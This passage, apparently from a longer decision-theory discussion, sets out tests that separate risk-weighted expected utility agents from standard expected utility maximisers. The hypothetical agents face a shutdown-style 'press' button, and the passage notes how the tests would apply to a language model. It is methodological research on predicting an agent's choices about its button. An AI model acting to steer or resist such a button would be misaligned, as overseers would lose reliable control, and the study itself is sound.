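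The testers therefore need a scale on which equal steps mean equal utility, which they can build from gambles at even odds. First they find the number of pages, y, that makes the agent indifferent between "0 or 200" and "y or 180". Then they find the number, z, that makes it indifferent between "y or 200" and "z or 180". The steps from 0 to y and from y to z are equal in utility whatever r is, because the probabilities never change. For Rhoda, each step is about 6.7 pages. For the square-root agent, the steps get longer as the total rises. If the testers measure payments in these steps instead of pages, the square-root agent's payments fall on a straight line, but Rhoda's still curve.

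A quicker check uses the faulty scanner and needs no scale. The testers adjust the number of stored pages until the agent is indifferent between a certain press and no press. They then set the press probability to one half and offer to make the outcome certain for a small fee. Rhoda would pay the fee, but no expected utility maximiser would, however curved its utility function. The risk-seeking agent would refuse, but would pay to move from certainty to even odds. An agent that valued each branch separately would make the same choices as Eulalie in this check, so the check detects only the standard form of REU.

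With a language model, the fee should be something the model actually loses within a task, since models asked about small sums tend to calculate expected values. The testers would also need the probability the model assigns to a press, and would need to hold its other pending gambles constant. They should repeat the test with different wordings and option orders. If the amounts the model gave up then followed no consistent line or curve, Neth's doubt would be justified for that model, and no value of r would predict what it does with its button.
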